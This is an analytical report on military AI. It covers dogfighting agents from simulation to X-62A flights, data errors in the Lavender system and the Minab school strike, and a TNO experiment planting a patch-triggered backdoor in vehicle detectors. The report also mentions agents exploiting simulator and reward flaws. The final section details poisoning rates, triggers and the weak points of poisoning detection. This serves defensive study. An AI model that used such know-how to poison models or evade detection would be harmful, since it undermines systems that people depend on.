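The r's are successive rewards, and γ, here 0.99, makes later ones count less. At fifty actions a second, a hit five seconds in the future counts 8 percent as much as an immediate one.

The simulator rewarded only damage to the opponent, which an untrained agent flying at random might never cause. Lockheed's team therefore added rewards for useful steps, such as getting behind the opponent, and penalties for flying too low. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, warn that such added rewards often encourage unintended behaviour. For two of the three specialised networks in Lockheed's agent, the reward did not depend on the side from which they attacked, so they learned to attack from every side, including head-on. The team made use of this, but an accidental omission would have had the same effect on the agent's behaviour.

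Unlike a classifier that mislabels a picture, an agent that makes a mistake changes its own next input, because the mistake puts the aircraft in a slightly different place, where the next decision may be worse. Lockheed's team saw this when it ran the same network on another type of graphics processor. The outputs differed by about one millionth, probably because the chips rounded numbers differently, and this was sometimes enough to turn a win into a loss. If, hypothetically, each step magnified a difference by a tenth of a percent, a difference of one millionth would grow to more than 3 over the 15,000 steps of a five-minute fight. The error rate on single decisions is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will do in a whole fight.

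Training also steers an agent towards the simulator's flaws. If a simulated jet loses too little speed in hard turns, the agent will learn that hard turns win and will spend much of its training in the part of the simulation that is wrong. It can also exploit a badly modelled opponent. One scripted opponent at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) could brake sharply when an attacker closed in from behind, to make the attacker overshoot. An agent that fought only this opponent might learn to wait for the braking, a tactic that would be useless against a pilot who kept his speed.

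The usual remedy is self-play, in which each new version of the agent fights a mixture of earlier versions. Lockheed added thirty other opponents, but the performance of its individual networks still depended on the opponent and the starting position. One network won an average of 28 fights in 100 against aggressive opponents and 22 against defensive ones. Self-play also covers only the tactics that some earlier version tried. Anyone who could tamper with the simulator or the reward might also use the training process to plant a backdoor.

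### The 2020 contest

DARPA began its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme in 2019 to find out whether pilots could come to trust such agents. It chose dogfighting, close-range combat between fighters, as the test problem. In August 2020 eight teams competed in a simulator that APL built. Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed Martin in the final. Its agent then won all five fights against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course, mainly with accurate head-on gun attacks.

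The simulator favoured this tactic. It gave each agent the opponent's exact position without sensor noise, and Aviation Week reported that Heron's agent exploited this with very fine control of its aircraft. The gun fired no simulated shells. The opponent simply lost health, at a rate per second of

(3000 − d) / 2500

whenever it was inside a cone two degrees wide in front of the attacker's nose, at a distance d between 500 and 3,000 feet. An agent that could hold its nose on a known point did not have to allow for the flight of a shell. According to The Washington Times (2024), the agent had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe, either. GTRI, a research institute at Georgia Tech that entered the contest, points out that fighter pilots do not typically take head-on shots or train in virtual reality, as the human in this match had to.

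The 5–0 score therefore measures the agent's performance in that simulator. In the last fight, the pilot survived the first passes by manoeuvring aggressively out of the agent's plane of flight, though he still lost. He may have begun to find a weakness in the agent, but one fight is not enough to tell.

### Twenty-one flights of the X-62A

ACE then moved to the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 belonging to the Air Force Test Pilot School in California. Agents from four developers first flew it in early December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The opponents and weapons were simulated. DARPA reported no major problems. It noted "some differences compared to simulation-based results" but did not list them.

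Official counts of the flights differ. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, reported 12 AI flight tests between 1 and 16 December 2022, but ACE shared those with a second programme on long-range combat. The Defense Department counted 21 ACE flights between December 2022 and September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024). These presumably include some of the December flights, but no account specifies how many. Demonstrations continued after 2023, according to DARPA's *ACE* page, so 21 is not the programme's final total.

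The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across the 21 flights, according to the Air Force article *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). That averages nearly 5,000 lines per flight. These changes show that the success came after repeated correction rather than directly from simulator training. They don't measure how much retraining the agents needed, because retraining changes a network's weights rather than its code. The long-range team could update its agents using flight data and fly them again within hours.

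Shield AI, which took part, describes such a correction in *Autonomy for the World*. One of its engineers writes that simulation did not match real flight exactly, and that pilots found the agent too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot. The pilots suggested a rule that tied closing speed to distance. The engineers added it to the training, and the company reports that precision and safety improved immediately.

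In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The crews began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks and ended with nose-to-nose passes, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disconnect the agent at any time, but Kohler writes that they never had to during the dogfights. The school's commandant, James Valpiani, said the agents broke none of the training rules, according to The Debrief. According to Shield AI, the limits included a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet, ten times the floor in the 2020 simulator, and at least 1,000 feet of separation from other aircraft. Before flying, Shield AI's agent was also expected to win more than 90 percent of the fights it started with an advantage and lose fewer than 10 percent of those it started on the defensive.

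The agent did not have to find its opponent, because both aircraft carried pods that exchanged their positions and movements by data link, the programme's manager, Ryan Hefron, told the defence news site TWZ and other reporters. Hefron stressed that the data contained some noise. Valpiani called it "perfect state data" and said that the team had still found many differences from the simulators. He declined to say who won, citing national security.

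A year later, the school tested software that keeps an aircraft within set limits whatever its pilot commands. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that the software passed all 14 test points in September 2024, including some in which the pilot tried to break the limits. A human was flying, so the test does not show how the software would work with an agent that had learned to press against those limits. The software also protects only against unsafe flying, so an agent could stay within the limits while chasing the wrong aircraft.

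### Centaur and later flights

Long-range combat, in which the pilots cannot see each other, depends more on sensors. In 2025 the German company Helsing and the Swedish manufacturer Saab tested Centaur, an agent for long-range combat, on Saab's Gripen E fighter over the Baltic Sea. Nearly everything public about these flights comes from the two companies. Helsing (2025) states that Centaur learned by self-play, gathering decades of simulated experience in as little as 24 hours. On flights between 28 May and 3 June, Centaur steered the jet and told the pilot when to fire, while a safety pilot stood ready to take over.

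Helsing writes that a second, human-flown Gripen acted as the opponent. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* specifies that only the third of three flights was against a real aircraft. It describes the first two as taking place "via a simulator", which probably means the opponent was simulated.

Centaur seems to have depended less on a cooperative opponent than the ACE agents did. According to Saab's release, *Saab Achieves AI Milestone With Gripen E* (ASDNews, 2025), Centaur tracked the target with sensor data. The team varied the starting distance, speed and angle, and switched off the data from the command network to test the agent's robustness. Helsing claims "human-level capabilities", but neither company's statement gives a win rate or a comparison with pilots, so outsiders can't check the claim.

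In autumn 2025 students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on Have Remy, a project on dodging missiles. According to Aerospace America, the agents trained in simplified simulations with randomised settings, the technique that the French group used for radar images. The best moved up to more realistic simulators, and at least five of them flew the X-62A on about six flights. On one flight, an agent rolled right and pushed the nose down to turn left, which lifted the crew out of their seats. The participants agreed that the agents had made the move from simulation to flight, but they were not judging whether the agents survived. The missiles were simulated, so the tests could not show whether a real missile would behave as the simulator assumed.

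The X-62A first used its own sensor data to intercept another aircraft in April 2026, in tests that the Air Force calls HAVE HEAT. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, reports that an agent steered the jet towards the other aircraft using live data from an infrared pod. *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), from the pod's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, reports 27 intercepts of a T-38 training jet in eight flights, but not how many attempts failed or whether the T-38 tried to escape. The tests were still a real advance on the earlier dogfight, in which the two jets had exchanged data throughout, as TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’* points out.

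Agents have since flown aircraft other than this special one. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit. The jet is one of a group that will be used to test several agents together.

### Measuring the realism of a simulated battle

*Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) states the common view that an agent keeps more of what it has learned when the simulator models aircraft, sensors and weapons more faithfully. Heslinga and colleagues at TNO tested a similar idea for ground operations, using a tool that helps commanders plan the capture of a village.

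The tool is far simpler than an air combat agent and does not learn by trial and error. It is a linear regression, which fits a straight line to simulated battles:

time left = a + b × houses secured

The team tested its predictions on one real exercise in Marnehuizen, a Dutch training village, where lasers and sensors had logged the movements and hits of 96 participants, including vehicles. In the simulated version, the attackers cleared the village house by house while the defenders moved at random. The team varied how far soldiers could see, how fast they moved and how often their shots succeeded, and treated each combination as a separate simulator.

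It then scored each simulator by how closely its soldiers' movements matched the recorded ones. The method pairs up points on the simulated and recorded paths, and the mismatch at each pair is roughly

(1 − α) × distance apart + α × difference in timing

Simulators with more realistic movement tended to produce better predictions. The correlation was positive for every α and clearest when α was close to 0, where the score depended almost entirely on the routes. But the team calls the coefficients "still quite low", and its conclusion that the planning tool's quality is "directly related" to the simulator's realism is stronger than that result supports.

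The evidence also comes from a single exercise, which supplied the standard of realism, the best value of α and the test of the predictions, so the relationship may not hold for another battle. Heslinga and colleagues give the length of the exercise as 20 hours in their description and 9 hours in their plots, without explaining the difference. A simulator can also get the duration right by accident, since simulated soldiers who walk too slowly but shoot too well might still clear the village in the right time.

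### A familiar aircraft and a familiar opponent

The X-62A flights tested the simulated aircraft's flight behaviour, the part of an air combat simulator that engineers can check best. Physicists understand how an F-16 flies, and Pope and colleagues describe the open-source flight model used in 2020 as very accurate. Every flight also gave the developers new data for correcting the agents and the aircraft models. The flights are solid evidence that an agent can now control a real jet through violent manoeuvres, and later flights on other aircraft strengthen that evidence.

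Recognising a target is a different task from flying, so an agent that flies well would not help the detectors that failed in snow or against camouflage. In the dogfights, the agent received the opponent's position and speed as numbers, so it did not have to tell an F-16 from a similar jet or see it through cloud. In HAVE HEAT, the pod tracked a real aircraft, but the published accounts mention only one target and no decoys or airliners that the agent had to leave alone.

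The opponents were familiar too. Valpiani told reporters that dogfighting suited the programme partly because the Air Force understands the tactics of one F-16 against another. An enemy would fly different aircraft, might send several at once, and would not follow training rules. Research on long-range agents still mostly covers one-on-one fights. Hefron compared the situation to a self-driving car that does well on a closed track and fails in downtown San Francisco. Valpiani said in July 2026 that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI would perform in real warfare. Developers can correct a wrong drag figure after one test flight, but they may not see an enemy's actual tactics until the fighting starts.

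## Data errors in the Lavender system and the Minab school strike

Mistakes in the records armies keep on real people and buildings can lead to a strike even when nobody has tampered with the data. This appears to have happened in two recent cases, although the governments and companies involved dispute important parts of both. In Gaza, according to an Israeli source, the Israeli military trained a system called Lavender partly on data about people who were not fighters. In the Iranian city of Minab, a US strike hit a school that an intelligence agency had apparently still labelled as a military target.

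### Scores for 2.3 million people

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by Yuval Abraham with the Hebrew site Local Call, made the system public in April 2024. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war in Gaza described software that scored almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Anyone above a threshold became a potential target, and at its peak the system marked 37,000 people.

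Lavender reportedly used information that Israel had collected on Gaza's residents through mass surveillance. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, doesn't name Lavender but gives examples of features that such a system could use, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Civilians also move and change phones during a war, so these features may then distinguish militants less well.

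A launcher detector learns from pictures with and without launchers. Woodcock and Rehak (2026), in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, describe a different method for Lavender, called positive-unlabelled learning. The training data covers a few confirmed militants and many people whose status is unknown. The software scores each person by how closely they resemble the confirmed militants.

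The method suits an army that can identify few of its opponents. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. The confirmed examples may therefore have been mostly prominent members, whose habits could differ from those of the junior operatives the army was now seeking.

### The 90 percent check

Officers at first used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and found that the system identified affiliation with Hamas with 90 percent accuracy. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them, according to the sources. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being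 a stamp of approval".

Because the sample contained only people whom Lavender had marked, the 90 percent figure measures precision. A random sample of that size estimates precision to within about three percentage points, so chance matters less than what the checkers counted as correct. "Affiliation with Hamas" is broader than membership of its military wing, since Hamas also ran Gaza's ministries and police. Suppose the checkers approved 270 people in a sample of 300, and 40 of those 270 were police officers or civil defence workers. Precision would be 90 percent for affiliation but only 77 percent for membership of the military wing. B. took the figure to mean that 10 percent of the people marked were outside the military wing, which would be true only if the checkers had used the narrower definition.

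The figure also applies only to the threshold in use when staff drew the sample. B. said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked at a lower threshold, and the system then began to mark civil defence workers and police officers. For example, if 10,000 people scored above a high threshold and 90 percent of them were militants, lowering the threshold to add 27,000 people, of whom 70 percent were militants, would reduce precision for the whole list to 75 percent. Applying a 10 percent error rate to 37,000 people gives 3,700 marked in error, but this may be too low because 37,000 was the system's peak output and may have included people added at a lower threshold.

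At a constant error rate, a longer list contains more mistakes. In earlier wars, the list of people whom the army would kill in their homes had only a few dozen names, and officers investigated each one. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that greater precision in single strikes can still lead to more deaths, because it makes many more attacks possible. Each error could also kill a whole household. Two of Abraham's sources said that the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative.

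### How a loose label spreads

One source who had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training examples included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, whom he did not consider militants. He objected that training on their communications would make the system more likely to select other civilians.

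A model learns whatever separates the labelled people from everybody else. If some of them work in civil defence, that may include night shifts, calls to hospitals and frequent contact with the police. The size of the effect depends on how much more common such a pattern is among the labelled people than in the population:

ratio = ((1 − m) × a + m × b) / g

Here m is the share of labelled people who are really civil defence workers, a is the share of militants who show the pattern, b is the share of civil defence workers who show it, and g is the share of the whole population who show it. In an invented example, half of all civil defence workers show the pattern, but only 0.1 percent of militants and 0.1 percent of the population do. With no wrong labels, the ratio is 1, so the pattern provides no evidence that somebody is a militant. If 100 of 1,000 labelled people are civil defence workers,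 the ratio rises to about 51, and the pattern becomes strong evidence.

In a population of 2.3 million, about 2,300 people would show it. They might include ambulance drivers, hospital technicians and a dispatcher's brother who shares her phone. Wrongly labelling 100 other people as operatives would raise the scores of all 2,300, even though nobody had labelled them as operatives.

Random mistakes do much less damage of this kind. If a clerk had mistakenly labelled 100 residents at random, only about 0.1 percent of them would show the pattern, and the ratio would stay at 1. A loose definition is worse because the people it wrongly includes have something in common.

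A definition can also be too loose before training begins. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) gives the example of a model that looks for men of fighting age connected to somebody in Hamas's political, military or administrative apparatus. Such a model would find many people, but its matches would do little to show whether an army may lawfully attack them.

### Phones that changed hands

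According to B, most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when an operative gave his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger, and the army bombed the new user at home. Checking for a male voice could not catch this error if the new user was also a man.

In such a case, the training labels could all be right, and the score could even be right about the phone's previous user. The mistake was in a record that officers consulted when they chose the target, which still linked the number to that person. Retraining the model would not correct that record. The ambulance drivers in the earlier example had accurate records, and the fault was in the model's weights, so updating records would not help them.

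### The Israeli military's denial and later evidence

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the account in its reply to the Guardian, and denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described the system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives its forces could attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. It also said commanders assess the expected civilian harm for each strike, which contradicts the claim about fixed numbers.

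The head of the data science centre in the military's Unit 8200 had publicly described a predictive tool in a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University. He said it found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. His team ranked the results and set a threshold, and had used the tool in May 2021 to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads. He stressed that people made the final decisions. The lecture may have concerned a forerunner of Lavender, so it doesn't prove how the army used Lavender after October 2023, but it does make it hard to believe that the military had only a database.

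The rest of the account depends on anonymous testimony, and the claim about training labels comes from a single source. The officers also disagree about timing. One said mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which would mean it ended at about the time the army approved the automatic use of Lavender. Another said the lists grew to tens of thousands some weeks later.

Evidence published since then has not settled these points. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, noted that there was no indication of any process for correcting the model while it was in use. In September 2026, Abraham and Rachel Szor presented *Naza*, a documentary in which soldiers describe the army's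 methods. No training data, test results or outside audits of Lavender appear to be public, so its error rate is unknown.

If the system really is only a database, a wrong entry can still mislead the analyst who consults it. Something like this seems to have happened in Iran.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an airstrike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor's Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the US strike was a war crime.

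Satellite images show that the school building once belonged to an adjacent naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The New York Times (2026) found that it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. Nearby watchtowers were gone, and the school had three public entrances, blue and pink walls, and a sports field painted on the asphalt. A Washington Post analysis, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), dates the wall between the school and the base to 2015 and the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. The Post adds that the school may still have had ties to the Guard's navy. Such ties would bear on who ran the school but would not make its pupils or classrooms military.

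A record from when the building was part of the base would therefore have been about ten years out of date on the day of the strike. The images can't show whether American planners relied on such a record. The evidence that they did comes from officials who spoke to reporters, mostly anonymously.

### What officials told reporters

According to people briefed on the preliminary findings, the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school building a military target when it passed the target data to US Central Command, which ran the war. The New York Times reported in March that investigators did not yet fully understand how the outdated data had reached Central Command. A US official told the Post that an intelligence error about the location probably caused the strike. Just Security traces the agency's label to the years when the building was part of the base.

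American analysts apparently noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of US press reports from 19 September. This record is probably the overlooked note about a school that The Decoder describes, drawing on the Los Angeles Times. If so, the US military had the right information seven years before the strike, but it was stored where planners did not look.

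The planners may also have ignored warnings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts a CNN report in which three sources described repeated alerts, built into the Pentagon's target-development platform, to re-verify old intelligence. Officials disregarded them for "expediency". Such an alert could have prompted somebody to look at a newer picture, though it would not itself have revealed that the building was a school.

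Accounts of AI's role conflict more. The US reports of 19 September said Pentagon investigators blamed over-reliance on AI, flawed intelligence and outdated images. Some Central Command staff had expected the Maven Smart System, the targeting software whose detection scores fell in Ukraine, to flag outdated or inconsistent information about potential targets. Palantir, which supplies Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. It also said there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

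Palantir's reply and the officials' account can both be true. Staff may have relied on Maven for a check that Palantir never promised, and taken the absence of a warning to mean the data was current. That would be over-reliance on the software even if it worked as designed. CNN's report of repeated alerts is harder to reconcile with the staff's expectation. The alerts may have appeared in a different program, or different people may have seen them.

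According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg has reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, by contrast, cites former military leaders who said the compound would have come from a target list that the US had compiled over decades. They said that military lawyers scrutinise that list and that reviewers would have looked at the targets again in the last day or two before the strike. On this account, AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. But Maven could have recommended a site already on the list, so Bloomberg's report doesn't show that an algorithm mistook a school for a base.

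The Vals AI trials, in which commercial models marked the same school in satellite images, don't settle the matter either, because they took place months after the strike and tested how other models interpret images.

The outdated label is the best supported of the reported causes, since several outlets confirmed it separately and it fits the satellite images. The claim that warnings were ignored comes from CNN's three sources. Over-reliance on AI is the hardest to assess, because that requires knowing what staff believed about the software, and nobody has published their statements.

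Human review gives little protection if the reviewers all consult the same wrong entry. Two reviewers who each independently catch 90 percent of errors will both miss one error in 100. If both only check that the target matches its database entry, they could miss every case where the entry is wrong. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He warned that AI that simply copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors.

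### Why accuracy scores miss both errors

A test can't reveal a mistake that is also in its labels, as with the crane that analysts took for a launcher. A model can even score higher by repeating the mistake. Suppose a test set lists 1,000 people as operatives, but 100 of them are civil defence workers. A model that marks all 1,000 has a recall of 100 percent, while a better model that marks only the 900 militants has a recall of 90 percent. Developers who choose by this score would discard the better model.

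Positive-unlabelled data contains no confirmed civilians, so when the model marks an unlabelled man, he may be a militant nobody knew about or a civilian the model has misclassified. Developers can't calculate a false-positive rate from such data without making assumptions about how many militants it contains. They can investigate a sample by hand, as the Israeli army reportedly did, but the result depends on the investigators' definition of a militant.

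A stale record can leave the test score unchanged for a different reason. Suppose a model ranks sites by military value using database entries that describe each building, and developers test it against the rankings of experienced analysts who read the same entries. If the entry for a school describes a naval building, the model and the analysts may both rank the school high, and the test will count the model's ranking as correct. The model has handled its input properly, but the test doesn't check the entry against the building.

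Even a test with perfect records gets older. If a share q of military sites turns civilian each year and nobody updates the entries, the share of wrong entries after t years is

1 − (1 − q)^t

If half a percent of the correct entries in a target list became wrong each year, a rate invented for illustration, about 49 in a list of 1,000 would be wrong after ten years. The model's test score would not change. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, but no published figure gives the age of the records for those targets.

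Finding such an error requires comparing the record with the actual place. Targeting experts cited by The Decoder suggest automatically checking records against services such as Google Maps and having people review any mismatch. After a strike, the US military's standard battle damage assessment can also reveal what the target really was. Zachary Cohen of CNN reported that the first two stages for Minab were complete within a week and indicated that the US was responsible. Military leaders held off for months on ordering the third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence. These analysts typically come from the Defense Intelligence Agency, so they would be examining an error in their own agency's data.

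The Pentagon opened a separate investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. On 26 November, almost nine months after the strike, O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

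## An experiment in poisoning a military vehicle detector

An outdated record like the one on the Minab school misleads by accident. Falsifying data on purpose is harder, because the attacker wants the model to pass every test until it suits him for it to fail. TNO, the Dutch institute that trained vehicle detectors on simulated pictures, tried such an attack on its own detectors. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDetect*, found that the attack worked poorly unless they falsified so many training images that an ordinary test would have exposed it. Attacks on other kinds of model have needed far less falsified data, but only part of that evidence applies to target detectors.

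### A patch in the corner of the image

The team built a small dataset, MilCivVeh, from public internet sources. Its 1,456 images show 2,438 labelled vehicles in three classes: civilian cars, military trucks and military tanks. The team then took two pretrained detectors, YOLOv3 and the newer YOLOv10, and trained them further on these images.

TNO adapted an attack that Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) had tested on everyday photographs in *BadDet*. They pasted a small coloured square into the top left corner of some training images and changed the label of every vehicle in those images to "military truck". If the attack works, the detector labels every vehicle a military truck when the square is in view and behaves normally otherwise. TNO preferred a visible patch to faint pixel changes because an enemy could attach a patch to a building or a tank, but would have to break into the opponent's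 systems to alter the pixels of live images.

The team tried nine patch sizes, from 10 to 50 pixels across. The table gives the lowest and highest results over those sizes. The team measured the attack success rate on test images that all carried the patch, and the F1 score on the same images without it.

| Detector and share of images poisoned | Attack success rate | F1 on clean images |
|---|---|---|
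| YOLOv3, none | – | 94.2 percent |
| YOLOv3, 30 percent | 17.3 to 28.9 percent | 77.4 to 86.0 percent |
| YOLOv3, 40 percent | 35.0 to 52.2 percent | 62.0 to 75.1 percent |
| YOLOv10, none | – | 94.9 percent |
| YOLOv10, 20 percent | 5.2 to 10.0 percent | 87.9 to 92.2 percent |
| YOLOv10, 30 percent | 17.3 to 39.4 percent | 79.9 to 86.1 percent |
| YOLOv10, 40 percent | 37.1 to 49.5 percent | 64.6 to 76.7 percent |

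The attack's highest success rate was 52.2 percent, but the poisoned detector's F1 score on clean images was then 71.5 percent, nearly 23 points below the clean detector's. A tester would notice a fall that large. At 20 percent poisoning the attack hardly worked, though the losses are easier to overlook, since a developer who has never trained a clean version may not know that 95 percent was possible.

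The 39.4 percent result looks like an outlier. Every other patch size gave 24 percent or less on the same detector at the same rate, and the team found no clear relation between patch size and success. It published one figure per setting, so chance may explain some of the scatter.

The attack had done better on ordinary photographs. Chan and colleagues poisoned 30 percent of the images in two public datasets and reached success rates of 75.7 and 48.5 percent with YOLOv3, with only a small loss in performance on clean images. MilCivVeh may be too small and too uniform for a fair comparison. Its vehicles are mostly large in the frame, and most pictures show them from the ground, so the results provide little evidence about drone imagery.

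Poison at these rates is also easy to find by hand. If a share r of the images carries a visible patch, the chance of finding at least one among n randomly chosen images is

1 − (1 − r)^n

If 30 percent of the images are poisoned, an inspector who looks at nine has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one poisoned image. If 1 percent are poisoned, the inspector would need to look at about 300 for a 95 percent chance. TNO realistically assumes that nobody will inspect every image in a large public dataset by hand, but a spot check of a few dozen images would have uncovered every attack in the table.

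### Patch or false labels

Liezenga and colleagues doubt that the patch caused most of the errors. The poisoned detectors also took vehicles for trucks in images without a patch, often as frequently as in the patched ones or more so. The attack success rate can't reveal this, because it counts every vehicle that the detector wrongly calls a truck, whatever the reason. A better measure of the backdoor would be

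effect of the patch = share wrongly called trucks with the patch − share wrongly called trucks without it

If a detector mistakes 22 percent of patched tanks and 20 percent of unpatched tanks for trucks, the attack's success rate is 22 percent, but the patch accounts for only 2 percentage points. The team did not publish the equivalent rate for unpatched vehicles in each setting, so outsiders can't calculate the difference.

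The published figures fit the team's suspicion. With YOLOv10, at both 20 and 30 percent poisoning, the patch size with the highest success rate also had the lowest F1 score on clean images, as one would expect if both numbers reflected the same general confusion about trucks. The 52.2 percent result is an exception, because its F1 score on clean images was the second best of the nine in its row. It came from the largest patch, which may have had its own effect.

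A successful backdoor usually does less damage to clean performance. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) trained simple classifiers on 8,000 small pictures of handwritten digits or clothing. In one experiment they gave some images random wrong labels. In another they added a white square to some images and relabelled all of those as one class. With 20 percent of the images altered, the random labels lowered accuracy by up to 7 points. The square lowered it by at most 3.3 points, and usually by about one point or less, while the backdoor's success rate was above 98 percent.

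Once a model has learned to react to the square, it associates the false labels with the square and can still classify other images correctly. If it hasn't, the false labels act as ordinary mistakes and spoil what it learns about every image. TNO's detectors lost between 18 and 32 points at 40 percent poisoning. The two studies used very different models and tasks, but a loss of that size looks more like the effect of mislabelling than of a working backdoor. TNO has therefore shown that an enemy could ruin a military detector with false labels, which was not in doubt, but has found only weak signs that an enemy could use them to plant a trigger.

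### Finding the patched images

The team also wrote a program, AutoDetect, to find patched images before anyone trains a model on them. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. The team trained the autoencoder on MS COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, so it rebuilds ordinary scenery well but makes larger errors on patterns that are rare in photographs, such as a garish square. AutoDetect averages the error over every area of 25 by 25 pixels, takes the highest average in the image, and compares it with the errors on images known to be clean. For the military dataset, the team used 99 clean images for this comparison.

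AutoDetect reached an AUROC of 0.941 on the military images and did slightly better on two public datasets, with 0.965 on MS COCO and 0.970 on VOC2007. AUROC is the probability that the program scores a randomly chosen patched image higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

PAD, a method for locating and removing patches, came close on the military images, with 0.902, but scored only 0.633 on MS COCO and needed far more computing time. PaDiM, which factories use to spot faulty products, scored 0.538 on the military images. Three other factory methods did no better than guessing on MS COCO, and the team dropped them. Such methods work when every picture shows nearly the same object, and photographs of vehicles vary too much. TRACE, which looks for signs of a patch in a trained detector's output, came closest on the public datasets. Its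 developers reported 0.924 and 0.939, but TNO did not run it on the military images.

An AUROC doesn't show how many clean images a developer would have to check or discard. At one threshold, AutoDetect correctly classified 95 percent of the images in VOC2007, half of which carried a patch. Suppose it misclassifies 5 percent of both patched and clean images, and an enemy has patched 100 images in a collection of 10,000. The program would flag 95 of them along with 495 clean ones, so only 16 percent of the flagged images would be patched. Somebody could still check those 590 images in an afternoon, with much less work than checking all 10,000.

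AutoDetect has more trouble with small patches. On MS COCO, its AUROC was 0.503 for patches 10 pixels across and 0.527 for patches of 15 pixels, barely better than guessing. Liezenga and colleagues question whether patches that small can do much harm, but the highest success rates at 30 percent poisoning came from these sizes, 10 pixels for YOLOv10 and 15 for YOLOv3. Averaging over smaller areas raised the AUROC for the 15-pixel patch to 0.831, but the 10-pixel patch reached only 0.632. Low-contrast patches, such as a picture of a banana with a white border, were also harder to detect than a checkerboard.

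The program examines pixels and ignores labels, so it can't detect attacks that change only labels, such as FLIP, a backdoor method that Zhao and colleagues describe. The team also expects AutoDetect to do badly against attacks that don't use a patch, such as faint changes spread over the whole image. It may also miss triggers that are ordinary objects. Researchers have used a T-shirt and a basketball, and an autoencoder trained on everyday photographs would probably rebuild both without much error.

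TNO used only digital patches and did not photograph a printed patch on a real vehicle. It also did not test whether a detector recovers after AutoDetect removes the images it flags.

### Why detectors have needed more poison than classifiers

Attacks on classifiers, which give one label to a whole image, need much less poisoned data. When Khan and Abusaqer patched 5 percent of the images (400), the attacks succeeded 97 to 100 percent of the time and lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) reports results at lower poisoning rates on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images. With a trigger in 1 percent of them, six networks gave the attacker's answer 92 to 99.8 percent of the time, while their accuracy on clean images stayed within about half a point of normal. At 0.1 percent, success ranged from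 under 1 percent to 87 percent across the networks.

Some targeting models do the same job as these classifiers. The French group's radar models, for example, take a small crop centered on one vehicle and assign it one of ten labels. There is no obvious reason why such a model would be harder to poison than a CIFAR-10 network, so the low poisoning rates probably apply to it too, at least for triggers that an attacker inserts digitally.

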